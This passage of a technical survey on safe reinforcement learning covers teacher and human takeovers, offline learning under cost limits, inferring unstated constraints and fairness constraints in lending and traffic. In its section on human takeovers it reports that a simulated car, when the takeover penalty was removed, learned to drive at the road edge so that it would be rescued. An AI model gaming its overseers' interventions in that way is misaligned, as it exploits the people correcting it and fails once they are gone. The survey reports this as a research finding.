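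SaGui's guide takes over only after something unsafe has happened. That is acceptable if the limit allows several unsafe steps per episode, but not if the first one wrecks the robot. SOOPER's fallback rule intervenes earlier, based on a forecast, but needs a model of the environment. SaGui's results also leave out the guide's training and any violations during it, though one guide can serve many tasks with the same hazards.

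### Learning from actions the student would not have chosen

When a teacher intervenes, the student has to learn from a mixture of its own actions and the teacher's, which differs from what its own policy would produce. It has little data on what would happen if it continued alone, so its value network has to extrapolate. Each value estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, so an error can spread to many earlier states.

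SaGui corrects for the mixture of actions by weighting each of the guide's steps by

π_student(a|s) / π_guide(a|s).

Suppose that in some state the guide brakes with probability 0.8 and the student with probability 0.2, and that both otherwise coast. Out of 100 guide steps, the 80 braking steps each have a weight of 0.25 and count as 20, while the 20 coasting steps each have a weight of 4 and count as 80, which matches the student's proportions. But a few rare steps with very large weights could destabilise learning, so SaGui limits the weights to between 0.1 and 2. The coasting steps then count as only 40, and braking makes up a third of the weighted data instead of a fifth.

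The weights don't correct for the guide having led the student into different states. Xue and colleagues prove that the gap between the states visited in training and those the student would visit alone is at most

w × γ/(1 − γ) × the average difference between the two policies,

where w is the teacher's share of control, weighted by how much the policies differ, and a gap of 2 means no overlap at all. With γ = 0.99 and an average difference of 0.5, a w of 1% limits the gap to about 0.5. Above about 4%, the bound guarantees nothing. To keep takeovers rare, TS2C penalises the student for the step just before each one.

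Daoudi and colleagues instead estimate an action's value on the assumption that the guide will continue to take over in its own region, which matches how the data were collected. This worked better in all their tasks than estimating the value of the student acting alone. However, it is suitable only if the guide stays in place after training.

A similar problem occurs with language models. *PIVOT* (2026) points out that a model that learns to continue from the opening of a teacher's solution doesn't necessarily learn to write such an opening itself.

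### Lane changes on a simulated highway

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies most of SaGui's design to motorway driving. Qisong Yang worked on both SaGui and the new algorithm, SRATRL. The teacher again learns without a task reward, on a simpler road. The student has to move to the right-hand lane at a good speed. The cost at each step is the fraction by which the gap to another vehicle falls short of the distance driven in 1.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the safe gap is 24 metres, so a gap of 18 metres has a cost of 0.25.

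The teacher takes over for the rest of the episode when the cost of the latest step exceeds a threshold τ. After each round of training, τ changes by

0.5 × (r* − r),

where r is the teacher's recent share of control and r* is a reference share. Of the four values tested for r*, 5% gave the highest reward.

This rule tends to push the teacher's share further from 5%. If the share is above 5%, τ falls, so the teacher intervenes more readily and its share tends to rise. If the share is below 5%, τ rises and takeovers become rarer still. That makes sense while the student is improving, because supervision stays strict until the student rarely needs it. But once τ is high, takeovers may be rare only because the threshold is lax. At τ = 0.5 and 20 metres per second, the teacher doesn't react until the gap is under 12 metres.

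As in SaGui, the student's reward includes an added term, λ log π_teacher(a|s), and each teacher step is weighted by π_student/π_teacher, clipped to fixed limits. A drawback is that the student learns least from the corrections that differ most from what it would have done. The added reward term partly compensates by favouring the teacher's choices in all the data.

| | SRATRL | PPO with multiplier | EGPO | Teacher's policy, fine-tuned |
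|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, simulated traffic (m/s) | 21.7 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.3 |
| Crashes per 100 episodes, simulated traffic | 1.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Speed, recorded traffic (m/s) | 21.9 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Crashes per 100 episodes, recorded traffic | 9 | 15 | 11 | 10 |

The figures for simulated traffic are averages over three traffic densities. SRATRL was 6.9% faster than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which has no teacher, and had 75% fewer crashes. Compared with EGPO, which does have a teacher, SRATRL was 4% faster and had half as many crashes, a difference of little more than one crash per 100 episodes. Huang and colleagues ran 100 test episodes per random seed but don't state the number of seeds, so chance could account for some of that difference.

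In the second test, the other vehicles followed paths recorded on a Californian motorway. SRATRL crashed far more often there and was barely safer than the fine-tuned teacher policy. Some of these crashes may be artificial, since replayed cars can't brake for the student. All the tests were simulated, and the researchers don't claim to guarantee that the cost limit will be met. They do prove a bound on how much the reward during training can differ from the teacher's, but at γ = 0.99 it restricts nothing unless the teacher has more than 99% of the control.

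The final student outperformed its teacher at medium traffic density. Both crashed in 1% of episodes, but the student averaged 21.8 metres per second, compared with the teacher's 18.8.

In this task, having a teacher was much worse than having none when the student couldn't learn properly from the teacher's actions. With SRATRL's extra reward and weighting removed, and the teacher taking over under a fixed setting, the student crashed in 34–39% of test episodes. A comparable learner with no teacher crashed in 6–9%. Restoring only the weighting lowered the student's crash rate to 13–24%.

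### When people take over

A student can also learn to exploit its teacher. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a simulated car with a person ready to take the wheel. When they removed the penalty for takeovers, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because being rescued raised its value estimates. In testing, with nobody to take over, the car kept leaving the road. Their method's penalty is smaller when the car's action was close to the person's, because people sometimes step in at the wrong moment.

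In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. They tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than after a single bad action. Their corrections were often poor, and the robot's final policy usually chose other actions that scored at least as well. For example, it might grasp an object from the left when the person had grasped it from the right. Treating such corrections as the right answer would pull the robot between two good solutions.

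Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying. Each step under human control earns a small bonus. To stop the robot from seeking human intervention, the bonus doesn't add to the value of earlier steps. A separate value network, trained only on the task reward, estimates future task reward. With a single network for both the bonus and the task reward, large bonuses made the robot perform worse.

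The bonus is meant to fade by itself as people intervene less and their steps become a smaller part of the stored data. The fading can be slow. If people control 20,000 of the first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, their share is still 2% after a million steps. A separate term that rewards imitation of the corrections has a fixed weight, so it doesn't fade.

On a real robot arm, Q-OIL had 10–50% higher success rates than the methods it was compared with and needed almost 30% less human effort, though only one person supervised these runs. On two harder two-armed tasks, it succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with 0% for the best competing method, and in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30%.

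People may also help too often. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that letting a robot explore within safety boundaries often works better than frequent guidance. Under its protocol, the operator lets the episode run out after a severe deviation instead of stepping in, and demonstrates the whole task after five failures in a row. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person remains ready to step in for safety. This arrangement may suit dangerous tasks better than relying on an operator's sense of progress, because a robot can be progressing well and still be about to hit someone.

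## What can be learned from recorded demonstrations?

Engineers often have only a record of past behaviour, such as driving logs or the results of clinical trials, rather than a teacher who can respond to the learner during training. Learning a policy from a fixed set of data, without collecting more, is called offline reinforcement learning. The baseline is the policy that produced the data, and the learner may know nothing about it except the actions it took. The learner can copy those actions, but to do better it has to judge actions that the baseline seldom or never tried.

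### Why rare actions mislead the learner

Overtaking at a bend may succeed only one time in ten, but if the log contains a single attempt and it succeeded, the estimated success rate is 100%. With 20 such bends and one recorded attempt at each, the chance that the estimate is 100% for at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated success rate will then overtake there every time.

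In ordinary reinforcement learning, this mistake gets corrected because the car tries to overtake and usually fails. An offline learner can't try the action, so the mistake remains. Neural networks add to the problem because they produce a value even for actions that don't appear in the data, and choosing the action with the highest value favours those that the network overestimates. The bias is reversed for costs, where the learner favours actions whose danger it underestimates.

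An offline learner has to stay close to the baseline, even a mediocre one, because it has no reliable estimates of how other policies would perform. SPACE, by contrast, uses the baseline to guide its search and can move away from it, since new trials soon show whether the change helped.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, turned this idea into a simple rule. Their method, SPIBB, requires the baseline's action probabilities and a count of how often each action occurs in each state. If an action occurs fewer than N times in a state, the learner copies the baseline's probability for it. The learner gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that occur at least N times. It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and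 repeats these steps until the policy stops changing.

The table shows one step of this for a car that enters a bend 100 times in the data, with N = 10. The last four columns give the probability of each action.

| Action | Times recorded | Estimated value | Baseline | Unrestricted learner | SPIBB | Looser SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 50 | 43 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Coast | 40 | 37 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
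| Accelerate | 8 | 60 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Swerve | 2 | 20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

If the eight recorded accelerations were lucky and accelerating is really worth only 10, the unrestricted learner earns 10, the baseline 37.5 and SPIBB 39.9. SPIBB accelerates as often as the baseline, so the lower value of accelerating reduces both returns equally. Its gain of 2.4 over the baseline comes entirely from braking instead of coasting, two actions with plentiful data.

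The looser version can lower the probability of a rare action but cannot raise it. Here it stops swerving and earns 40.4. But if swerving were really worth 80, the looser version would earn less than the strict one because it stopped swerving. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes the strict version as "safety-proven" and the looser one as "empirically-improved".

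Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strict version's expected reward is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √[ (2/N) ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ] − (estimated improvement over the baseline).

V_max is the highest possible total reward, |X| is the number of states, and |A| is the number of actions. Raising N strengthens the guarantee but makes the learner copy the baseline more often.

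One test problem is a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With N = 20 and δ = 5%, the first term of ζ is about 128, far more than the maximum reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To reduce that term to 0.1, the learner would have to keep copying an action until it had been recorded about 33 million times.

The experiments are much more encouraging. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets for the grid and trained a policy on each. On average, ordinary offline learning beat the baseline, but it fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a very large dataset. In the worst 1% of runs, the looser SPIBB still beat the baseline. The strict version did slightly worse and could fall below the baseline when both N and the dataset were small.

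On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary offline learning was safe and performed better than SPIBB, which was too cautious with small datasets. With a very good baseline, only SPIBB was safe. A neural-network version of SPIBB replaces exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. On a simulated helicopter task, a standard network did worse than the baseline, while SPIBB improved the average result and, with N of at least 8, the worst 10% of runs.

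So far, "safe" has meant no worse than the baseline *in reward*. In the table, SPIBB raises the probability of braking from 50% to 90%. If the car may brake only five times per episode, this change could break a limit that the baseline met. Subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the car brakes wouldn't rule this out, because a large enough gain in reward elsewhere can outweigh the extra penalties. Constraints therefore need to be checked separately, for example with the high-confidence tests that some researchers use for fairness.

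### Meeting a cost limit without new trials

Offline safe reinforcement learning adds the cost limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual problem as maximising expected reward while limiting both expected cost and divergence from the recorded behaviour. These are the same three quantities as in SPACE. But when the two limits conflict, an offline learner can't simply loosen the divergence limit, because its cost estimates become unreliable further from the data.

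Conflicts are common because the data usually mix safe and unsafe behaviour. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that imitating such data can break the limit, while discarding the unsafe episodes can remove the most rewarding behaviour. For the two-action car, suppose half the recorded laps come from a driver who goes fast on 80% of laps and half from one who goes fast on 5%. Cloning all the laps makes the car drive fast on 42.5% of laps, which is over the limit of 30%. Cloning only the cautious driver gives 5%. Yet both actions are common in the data, so the data contain enough information to find the best allowed policy, which drives fast on 30% of laps.

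Unsafe episodes also show where the danger is. When Keswani and colleagues trained their method on only the 20% of episodes with the lowest cost, its reward on a 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.81 to 0.46 for a simulated ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 for a hopping robot. It hardly changed for a third robot. None of the three policies had any violations, so the learner became more cautious when it had seen less danger.

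Lagrange multipliers are hard to use offline because the learner can't measure its policy's cost and has to set the multiplier from an estimate. If the estimate is too low, the multiplier will be too low as well, and the learner can't run new trials to discover the mistake. O3SRL, the algorithm in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still uses a multiplier, which it adjusts in a loop around an existing offline learner. "Online" in the title refers to the optimisation technique, not to new trials.

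### Separate goals for safe and dangerous states

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, avoids weighing reward against cost. It first estimates how hazardous each state is. States without a violation score −1, and states with one score 25. A state's hazard is roughly the highest score the agent will still reach if it acts as safely as the recorded actions allow. A car speeding towards a wall has a positive hazard even before it hits the wall if no recorded action would stop it in time.

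For a recorded action that looks safe in a safe state, FOCAL trains the policy to minimise

(distance from the recorded action)² − λ × (estimated reward).

In dangerous states, FOCAL minimises the same squared distance plus a multiple of the estimated hazard. Each recorded step therefore pushes the policy towards either more reward or less danger, but never both. FOCAL skips steps in which the recorded driver took a risky action in a safe state.

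The squared distance keeps the policy near the data. If the recorded steering angle was 0.20, λ is 0.1 and the estimated reward rises by 1 for each unit of steering, the new target is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Many other methods copy each recorded action with a weight of exp(advantage/τ), which can greatly amplify errors. With τ = 0.5, overestimating an advantage by 2 multiplies the weight by e⁴, or about 55. When Keswani and colleagues used capped weights of this kind in FOCAL, the cost fluctuated more on both tasks they tried and exceeded the limit several times during training.

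At each step, the trained policy generates 16 possible actions, rejects those with a positive predicted hazard, and takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If it rejects all 16, it takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard. The 16 actions vary less when the state is close to danger.

Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 tasks from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a standard benchmark. Each cell shows the average reward, where 1 is the best return in the data, followed by the average cost, where 1 is the limit. FISOR is an earlier method that also estimates hazards.

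| Tasks | Cloning all the data | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium robots (9) | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym robots (8) | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

Of the eight methods tested, only FOCAL and FISOR kept their average cost within the limit on every task. FOCAL also ran about 12 times faster, which matters for a robot that has to react quickly.

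These averages hide some failures. On one navigation task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit. On three tasks where violations occurred, FOCAL's hazard estimates had also classified the chosen action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation. Keswani and colleagues therefore don't claim that the policy is safe in every state.

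### Asking for a certain reward and cost

Hu and colleagues' method, QPT, uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It learns to predict the next recorded action from the last few steps and the total reward and cost over the rest of that episode. After training, a user can ask for a high reward with a cost of at most 10, for example, and can change the limit later without retraining.

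A user might make an impossible request, such as a reward of 100 at a cost of 5 when the best recorded episode within that cost earned 60. QPT therefore adds training examples that pair each impossible request with the best episode within the cost limit.

This alone would still be imitation, so the training objective also favours actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. On the hopping-robot task, adding only the reward term gave a reward of 0.85 and a cost of 0.99, right at the limit. Adding only the cost term gave a reward of 0.15 and a cost of 0.22, and adding both gave a reward of 0.69 and a cost of 0.51. The full method generates actions for several requests at once and picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those that fit the remaining cost budget. It reached a reward of 0.88 and a cost of 0.45.

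QPT stayed within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks tested, and a much simpler method, cloning only the safe episodes, did so on 37. QPT's average reward was slightly higher on the two groups of robot tasks (0.42 against 0.36, and 0.62 against 0.58) and about twice as high on the driving tasks (0.71 against 0.36). The simpler method is probably worth trying first when there are plenty of safe recordings.

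Nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks appear in both papers with the same cost limit. On those, QPT averaged a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.58, compared with 0.47 and 0.39 for FOCAL, so QPT got slightly more reward by using more of the allowed cost. The way results were chosen may also have favored QPT. Hu and colleagues report the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit in evaluation. Choosing this way requires running the policies, which someone with only recorded data can't do. FOCAL used the same settings for all tasks.

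### Why fine-tuning can fail at first

Once an offline policy is reasonably safe, a limited number of new trials could improve it. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* found that continuing to train such a policy with a standard online algorithm can be worse than starting from scratch. The table shows results for a ball that earns reward by circling inside a safe zone, with a cost limit of 20. The offline policy began with a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. Each update used three episodes.

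| | Reward / cost after 100 updates | Reward / cost after 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline policy, trained further | 55 / 0 | 177 / 18.5 |
| Learning from scratch | 171 / 89 | 242 / 10.9 |
| Marvel | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 |

An inherited Lagrange multiplier can be thousands of times too high, and inherited cost estimates can also hold the learner back. Many offline methods deliberately overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, which is sensible when the learner can't run new trials. Most recorded steps have no cost, so familiar actions are estimated to have almost none. Even when new trials become possible, the learner therefore keeps to familiar actions, its cost stays far below the limit, and its reward barely improves.

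Marvel, the paper's own method, first re-estimates the offline policy's reward and cost from the same recordings, this time without the pessimism. It also adds a bonus in states where the policy doesn't strongly favor one action. The policy doesn't change at this stage. In the ball task, the original estimates tended to rank better recorded actions below worse ones, with a rank correlation of −0.39 between estimated and actual reward. After the correction, the correlation was 0.83.

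Marvel then starts the new trials with a PID-controlled multiplier that responds more strongly when the average cost is above the limit than when it is below. Both parts are necessary. The cost took much longer to fall with the new estimates alone, and the learner made about as little progress as before with the new controller alone.

On the six tasks in the main comparison, Marvel's cost was within the limit at both checkpoints. It could still spike early in fine-tuning, so a safe offline policy doesn't guarantee that later training is safe. The results also depend on the offline method, since with a different one, Marvel's cost on a car task was still 60 after 100 updates, three times the limit. On one easy task, learning from scratch had caught up after 500 updates, so the recordings saved time there but didn't lead to a better policy.

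*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses people's preferences to learn a set of skills offline, and the online learner only has to decide how to combine them. Learning to combine the skills took far fewer new trials than learning from scratch.

### When nobody has stated the constraint

FOCAL, QPT and Marvel need data in which every step has a recorded cost. Experts often follow rules that nobody has written down, so a recording shows only what they did. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an algorithm estimates these rules from what the experts avoid.

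Constraints are hard to infer from demonstrations because many different rules fit the same behaviour. Suppose a delivery driver always uses a 20-minute route, although a 12-minute route crosses a bridge and a 10-minute route crosses the bridge and passes a school. The bridge alone may be off limits, or both the bridge and the school, or every road the driver has never used. The driver's behaviour also doesn't show whether a 30-minute route is allowed, because the driver would have no reason to take it either way. Demonstrations can therefore reveal a constraint only where breaking it would have given the demonstrator a better result.

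All these explanations fit the recorded trips equally well, but they differ on whether the car may take the fastest route to a new destination when that route passes only the school. A common solution is to assume the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations, which here would send the car past the school. Finding that set is computationally intractable in general, so algorithms have to approximate it. Forbidding everything the expert never did would be safer, but the learner could then hardly do anything new.

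SafeQIL, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, looks for a middle way without trying to identify the rules. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations. In effect, the learner's reward is

φ × (task reward) + (1 − φ) × ln φ.

With a task reward of 1, a familiar state with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89, and an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. A bad state can still have a reasonable long-run value if the agent can get back to familiar ground from it. SafeQIL also discourages estimates for unfamiliar states from exceeding the value of a similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula picks the demonstrated state with the *lowest* similarity, presumably by mistake.)

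The researchers tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. Unlike the offline methods, SafeQIL also learns from new trials. The cells show reward and cost per episode. SAC is the same learning algorithm without a constraint, and VICRL infers an explicit constraint.

| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 11.4 / 0 |
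| Run in a circle | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press the right button | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, but a cost of 29 to 70 remained where the human had none. The human also earned more reward on three of the four tasks, and SafeQIL's reward was negative on the last two. The researchers conclude that SafeQIL consistently has lower costs than methods that infer constraints, but VICRL had a lower cost on three tasks, although its reward collapsed on two of them. They also tuned the algorithms' settings for a good balance of reward and cost, which would be impossible if the cost were unknown.

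More demonstrations generally made the results worse, both for SafeQIL and for the methods it was compared with. The researchers suspect that the human demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so that the larger datasets contained different responses to nearly the same situation. A more basic weakness is that the classifier measures whether a state is familiar rather than whether it is safe, so it treats a harmless state that the expert never needed to visit the same as a forbidden one.

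An earlier paper, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025), uses closeness to the expert as the constraint. The learner maximises reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps KL(expert ‖ learner) below a limit. Because the expert comes first in the divergence, it can be estimated from recorded actions alone, as the average of −ln π(a|s). For example, if the learner gives every recorded action a probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 0.11. However, the measure covers only states that the expert visited, and if the expert breaks the rules, the learner can lower the divergence by breaking them too.

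Asking people about bad behaviour as well as good would remove some of the ambiguity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trains a cost model on people's preferences about existing data, then corrects it during later training using labels on small batches of new trajectories. Such labels could show that the road past the school is fine, which the learner couldn't find out from any number of trips along the 20-minute route.

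## Can the same methods enforce fairness?

PCPO and SPACE can enforce any fairness rule that a designer can write as a cost with a limit on its expected total. Yang and colleagues did this in the two traffic tasks, which cap how long a light may stay red and how long a human driver may be stuck at low speed. The costs at each step are

C_grid = Σ 1[ t_i,red > 7 ]

C_bottleneck = Σ 1[ t_i,slow > 10 ].

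Here t_i,red is how many seconds light i has been red without a break, and t_i,slow is how many seconds in a row human driver i has been below 5 metres per second. The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each step adds the number of lights or drivers over the cap. Because the limit on the average cost is zero in both tasks and these costs can't be negative, a policy that meets it has zero probability of a violation in any episode, which a limit on the average doesn't usually guarantee.

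### What a cap protects

The caps stop the agent from raising average speed by making a few people wait very long. Without them, it could hold up two cars on a side road for minutes to benefit two hundred on the main road. But the first cost counts lights rather than drivers, so if each green phase lets only one car through, the tenth car in the queue waits through ten red phases without adding to that cost. A driver who crawls for 9 seconds, speeds up for one and crawls again isn't counted either.

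Neither rule compares groups of people. If every light stays red for 2 seconds in one neighbourhood and 7 seconds in another, the cost is zero. If both neighbourhoods wait 8 seconds, the treatment is equal but breaks the limit.

A designer can also guarantee each group a minimum reward. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) tests this on a problem where the most rewarding policy benefits one group forever, with an average reward of at most 0.3. When the required minimum was 0.04, every group reached it after a few iterations. Higher minimums brought the groups closer together but lowered the total reward. Such a minimum is still an ordinary cost limit, with the group's reward counted as a negative cost.

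### Limiting the gap between groups

Most research on group fairness limits the difference between groups instead. In lending, demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, while equality of opportunity requires them only among applicants who would repay.

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, extend these rules to repeated decisions. They separate the bank's reward, its profit, from the applicants' benefit, which is 1 for each loan offered. If J_A and J_B are the expected total benefits for a member of each group, the constraint is

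|J_A − J_B| ≤ ε.

In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, Blandin and Kash (2024) warn against comparing the decision-maker's utility across groups when it differs from the groups' own utility. For example, a bank could earn the same profit from two groups while lending to far fewer people in one of them.

In principle, the gap fits the CMDP framework. If people never change group, and the groups make up shares p_A and p_B of applicants, J_A − J_B is the expected total of a cost that equals 1/p_A for each loan to group A and −1/p_B for each loan to group B. One constraint limits this total, and a second with the signs reversed limits the gap in the other direction. When the dynamics are known and there are few states, Wen and colleagues find the best fair policy exactly with a linear program.

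### Why a difference is harder to control

The gap between two groups' approval rates is harder to estimate than the overall rate. Suppose a bank approves half of its 900 applicants from group A and half of its 100 applicants from group B. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the overall approval rate but 5.3 points for the gap, because group B is so small.

Caution is also more complicated for a gap between groups than for a braking limit, where a learner can overestimate every cost. For a gap, it has to overestimate one group's benefit and underestimate the other's, then check the reverse. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for every pair of groups, building on OptPess-LP. They prove that, with high probability, every policy used during training is fair. Their learner needs a starting policy whose gap is below the limit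 by a known margin, such as approving everyone when the benefit is the number of loans.

Other definitions of benefit may not offer such an easy starting point. A car can meet any braking limit by never braking, but a policy that treats everyone alike can still leave a gap in benefit between groups. If the benefit is a person's credit score, and the groups start with scores that no lending policy can equalise, Wen and colleagues' problem has no fair solution.

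For neural networks, Satija and colleagues update one group's policy at a time. The other groups' totals then stay constant, and the rule becomes two ordinary limits:

J_A ≤ J_B + ε and J_A ≥ J_B − ε, with J_B fixed.

*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same trick for several tasks at once. With it, CPO and related methods can again handle the problem, at least when each group can have its own policy. But the constraint doesn't favour improving outcomes for the worse-off group over worsening them for the better-off one. In a navigation example from Satija and colleagues, the group that could reach the goal sooner takes a longer route so that both groups need about the same time. They acknowledge this as a limitation.

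### How equal treatment now can widen gaps later

*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) requires parity or equal opportunity at every time step. This requirement can backfire when decisions affect people's later prospects, even though it sounds stricter than a limit on totals. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, credit this finding to a 2018 paper by Lydia Liu and others (not the Liu behind OptPess-LP).

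Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 1 and a default lowers it by 2. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. Some applicants repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. The more reliable applicants make up 60% of group A but only 20% of group B. A loan raises a more reliable applicant's score by 0.7 on average and lowers a less reliable applicant's score by 0.5.

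| Bank's policy | Approved, A / B | Average score change, A / B | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit, no fairness rule | 60% / 20% | +0.42 / +0.14 | 0.28 |
| Equal rates, group B is 10% of applicants | 60% / 60% | +0.42 / −0.06 | 0.48 |
| Equal rates, groups of equal size | 20% / 20% | +0.14 / +0.14 | 0 |

In each row, the bank chooses the most profitable policy that the rule allows. When group B is small, the bank meets the parity rule by lending to people in group B who will probably default. Their scores fall, and the gap between the groups grows faster than it would with no fairness rule. When the groups are the same size, the bank instead turns away good applicants from group A, and the existing gap never closes.

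*Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) splits the gap in total reward between two groups into differences in their reward functions, the policies applied to them and the states they reach. A fairness rule about today's approvals doesn't control which states people reach later, so it can conflict with long-term fairness. But *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) finds that one short-term requirement, which it calls benefit fairness, need not conflict with long-term fairness.

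Jabbari and Wang limit the gap in average scores directly. They prove that meeting this limit in a single round can cost a lender nearly all its profit, even if the two groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the cost can vanish if the lender accepts early losses. In the example above, lending to an applicant who repays with probability 0.7 loses the bank 0.5 on average but raises the applicant's score by 0.1, so they may become profitable later. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, lending to everyone whose score a loan would probably raise narrowed the gap and earned more than three other policies, including one that maximised immediate profit. The proofs assume that most such borrowers keep improving, and the policy makes no loans to people whose scores are too low for a loan to help.

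### When rejected applicants leave no evidence

Equality of opportunity is also hard to measure, because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Among approved applicants, the approval rate is 100% in both groups, so a gap calculated from them is always zero, however many creditworthy people the bank has turned away.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, tested the consequences in simulated lending. Applicants had credit scores from 1 to 10, which rose by one after a repayment and fell by one after a default. Among people able to repay, the gap in approval rates between groups had to stay within 0.05. Their algorithm, SELLF, trains a second model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It penalises the policy when the estimated gap exceeds half the limit, leaving the other half as a margin for prediction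 errors. It also discourages a sharp divide between accepted and rejected applicants, so that some risky applicants get loans and provide data.

| Algorithm | True gap | Final balance (start: 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness rule | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR, told who would repay | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

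FOCOPS, ELBERT and POCAR all had a fairness constraint or penalty, but the measured gap was always zero, so it had no effect. SELLF met the limit without data on who would have repaid, but profit, excluding the starting balance, fell by 61%, from 625 to 246. These are averages over ten runs of a simple simulation.

The other two simulations were harder. The school admissions simulation required the groups' chances of passing an exam to become equal. No algorithm met the limit; SELLF's gap was 0.12 and PPO's was 0.15. The bail simulation required equal accuracy across groups. FOCOPS finished with exactly its starting balance, which suggests that it released nobody. It still had a gap of 0.13, which can happen because refusing everyone is correct more often for the group with more reoffenders.

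### Testing a policy before its release

The Seldonian approach, which Philip Thomas and co-authors presented in 2019, puts the constraint at the point of release. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure g of unwanted behaviour, such as the gap minus the allowed gap, and a probability of error δ. The algorithm must satisfy

P( g(released policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

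The algorithm typically splits the data in two. It uses the first part to search for a promising policy and the second to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. The search must not use the second part, because it favours policies that look fair by luck, just as an offline learner favours actions that happened to go well in the data. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm releases the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the existing policy stays in place.

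The test can require a lot of data. Suppose the limit on the gap in approval rates is 5 percentage points, δ is 5%, and a new policy has a measured gap of 2 points. With 1,000 held-out applicants from each group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives an upper bound of 11.4 points on the true gap, so the policy fails. With the same measured gap, it would need nearly 10,000 applicants from each group to pass.

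This approach grew out of high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and two co-authors proposed in 2015 for reward. That method estimates a new policy's reward from episodes recorded under the old one. It weights each episode's total reward by the same kind of ratio that SaGui uses for single steps, multiplied over the whole episode:

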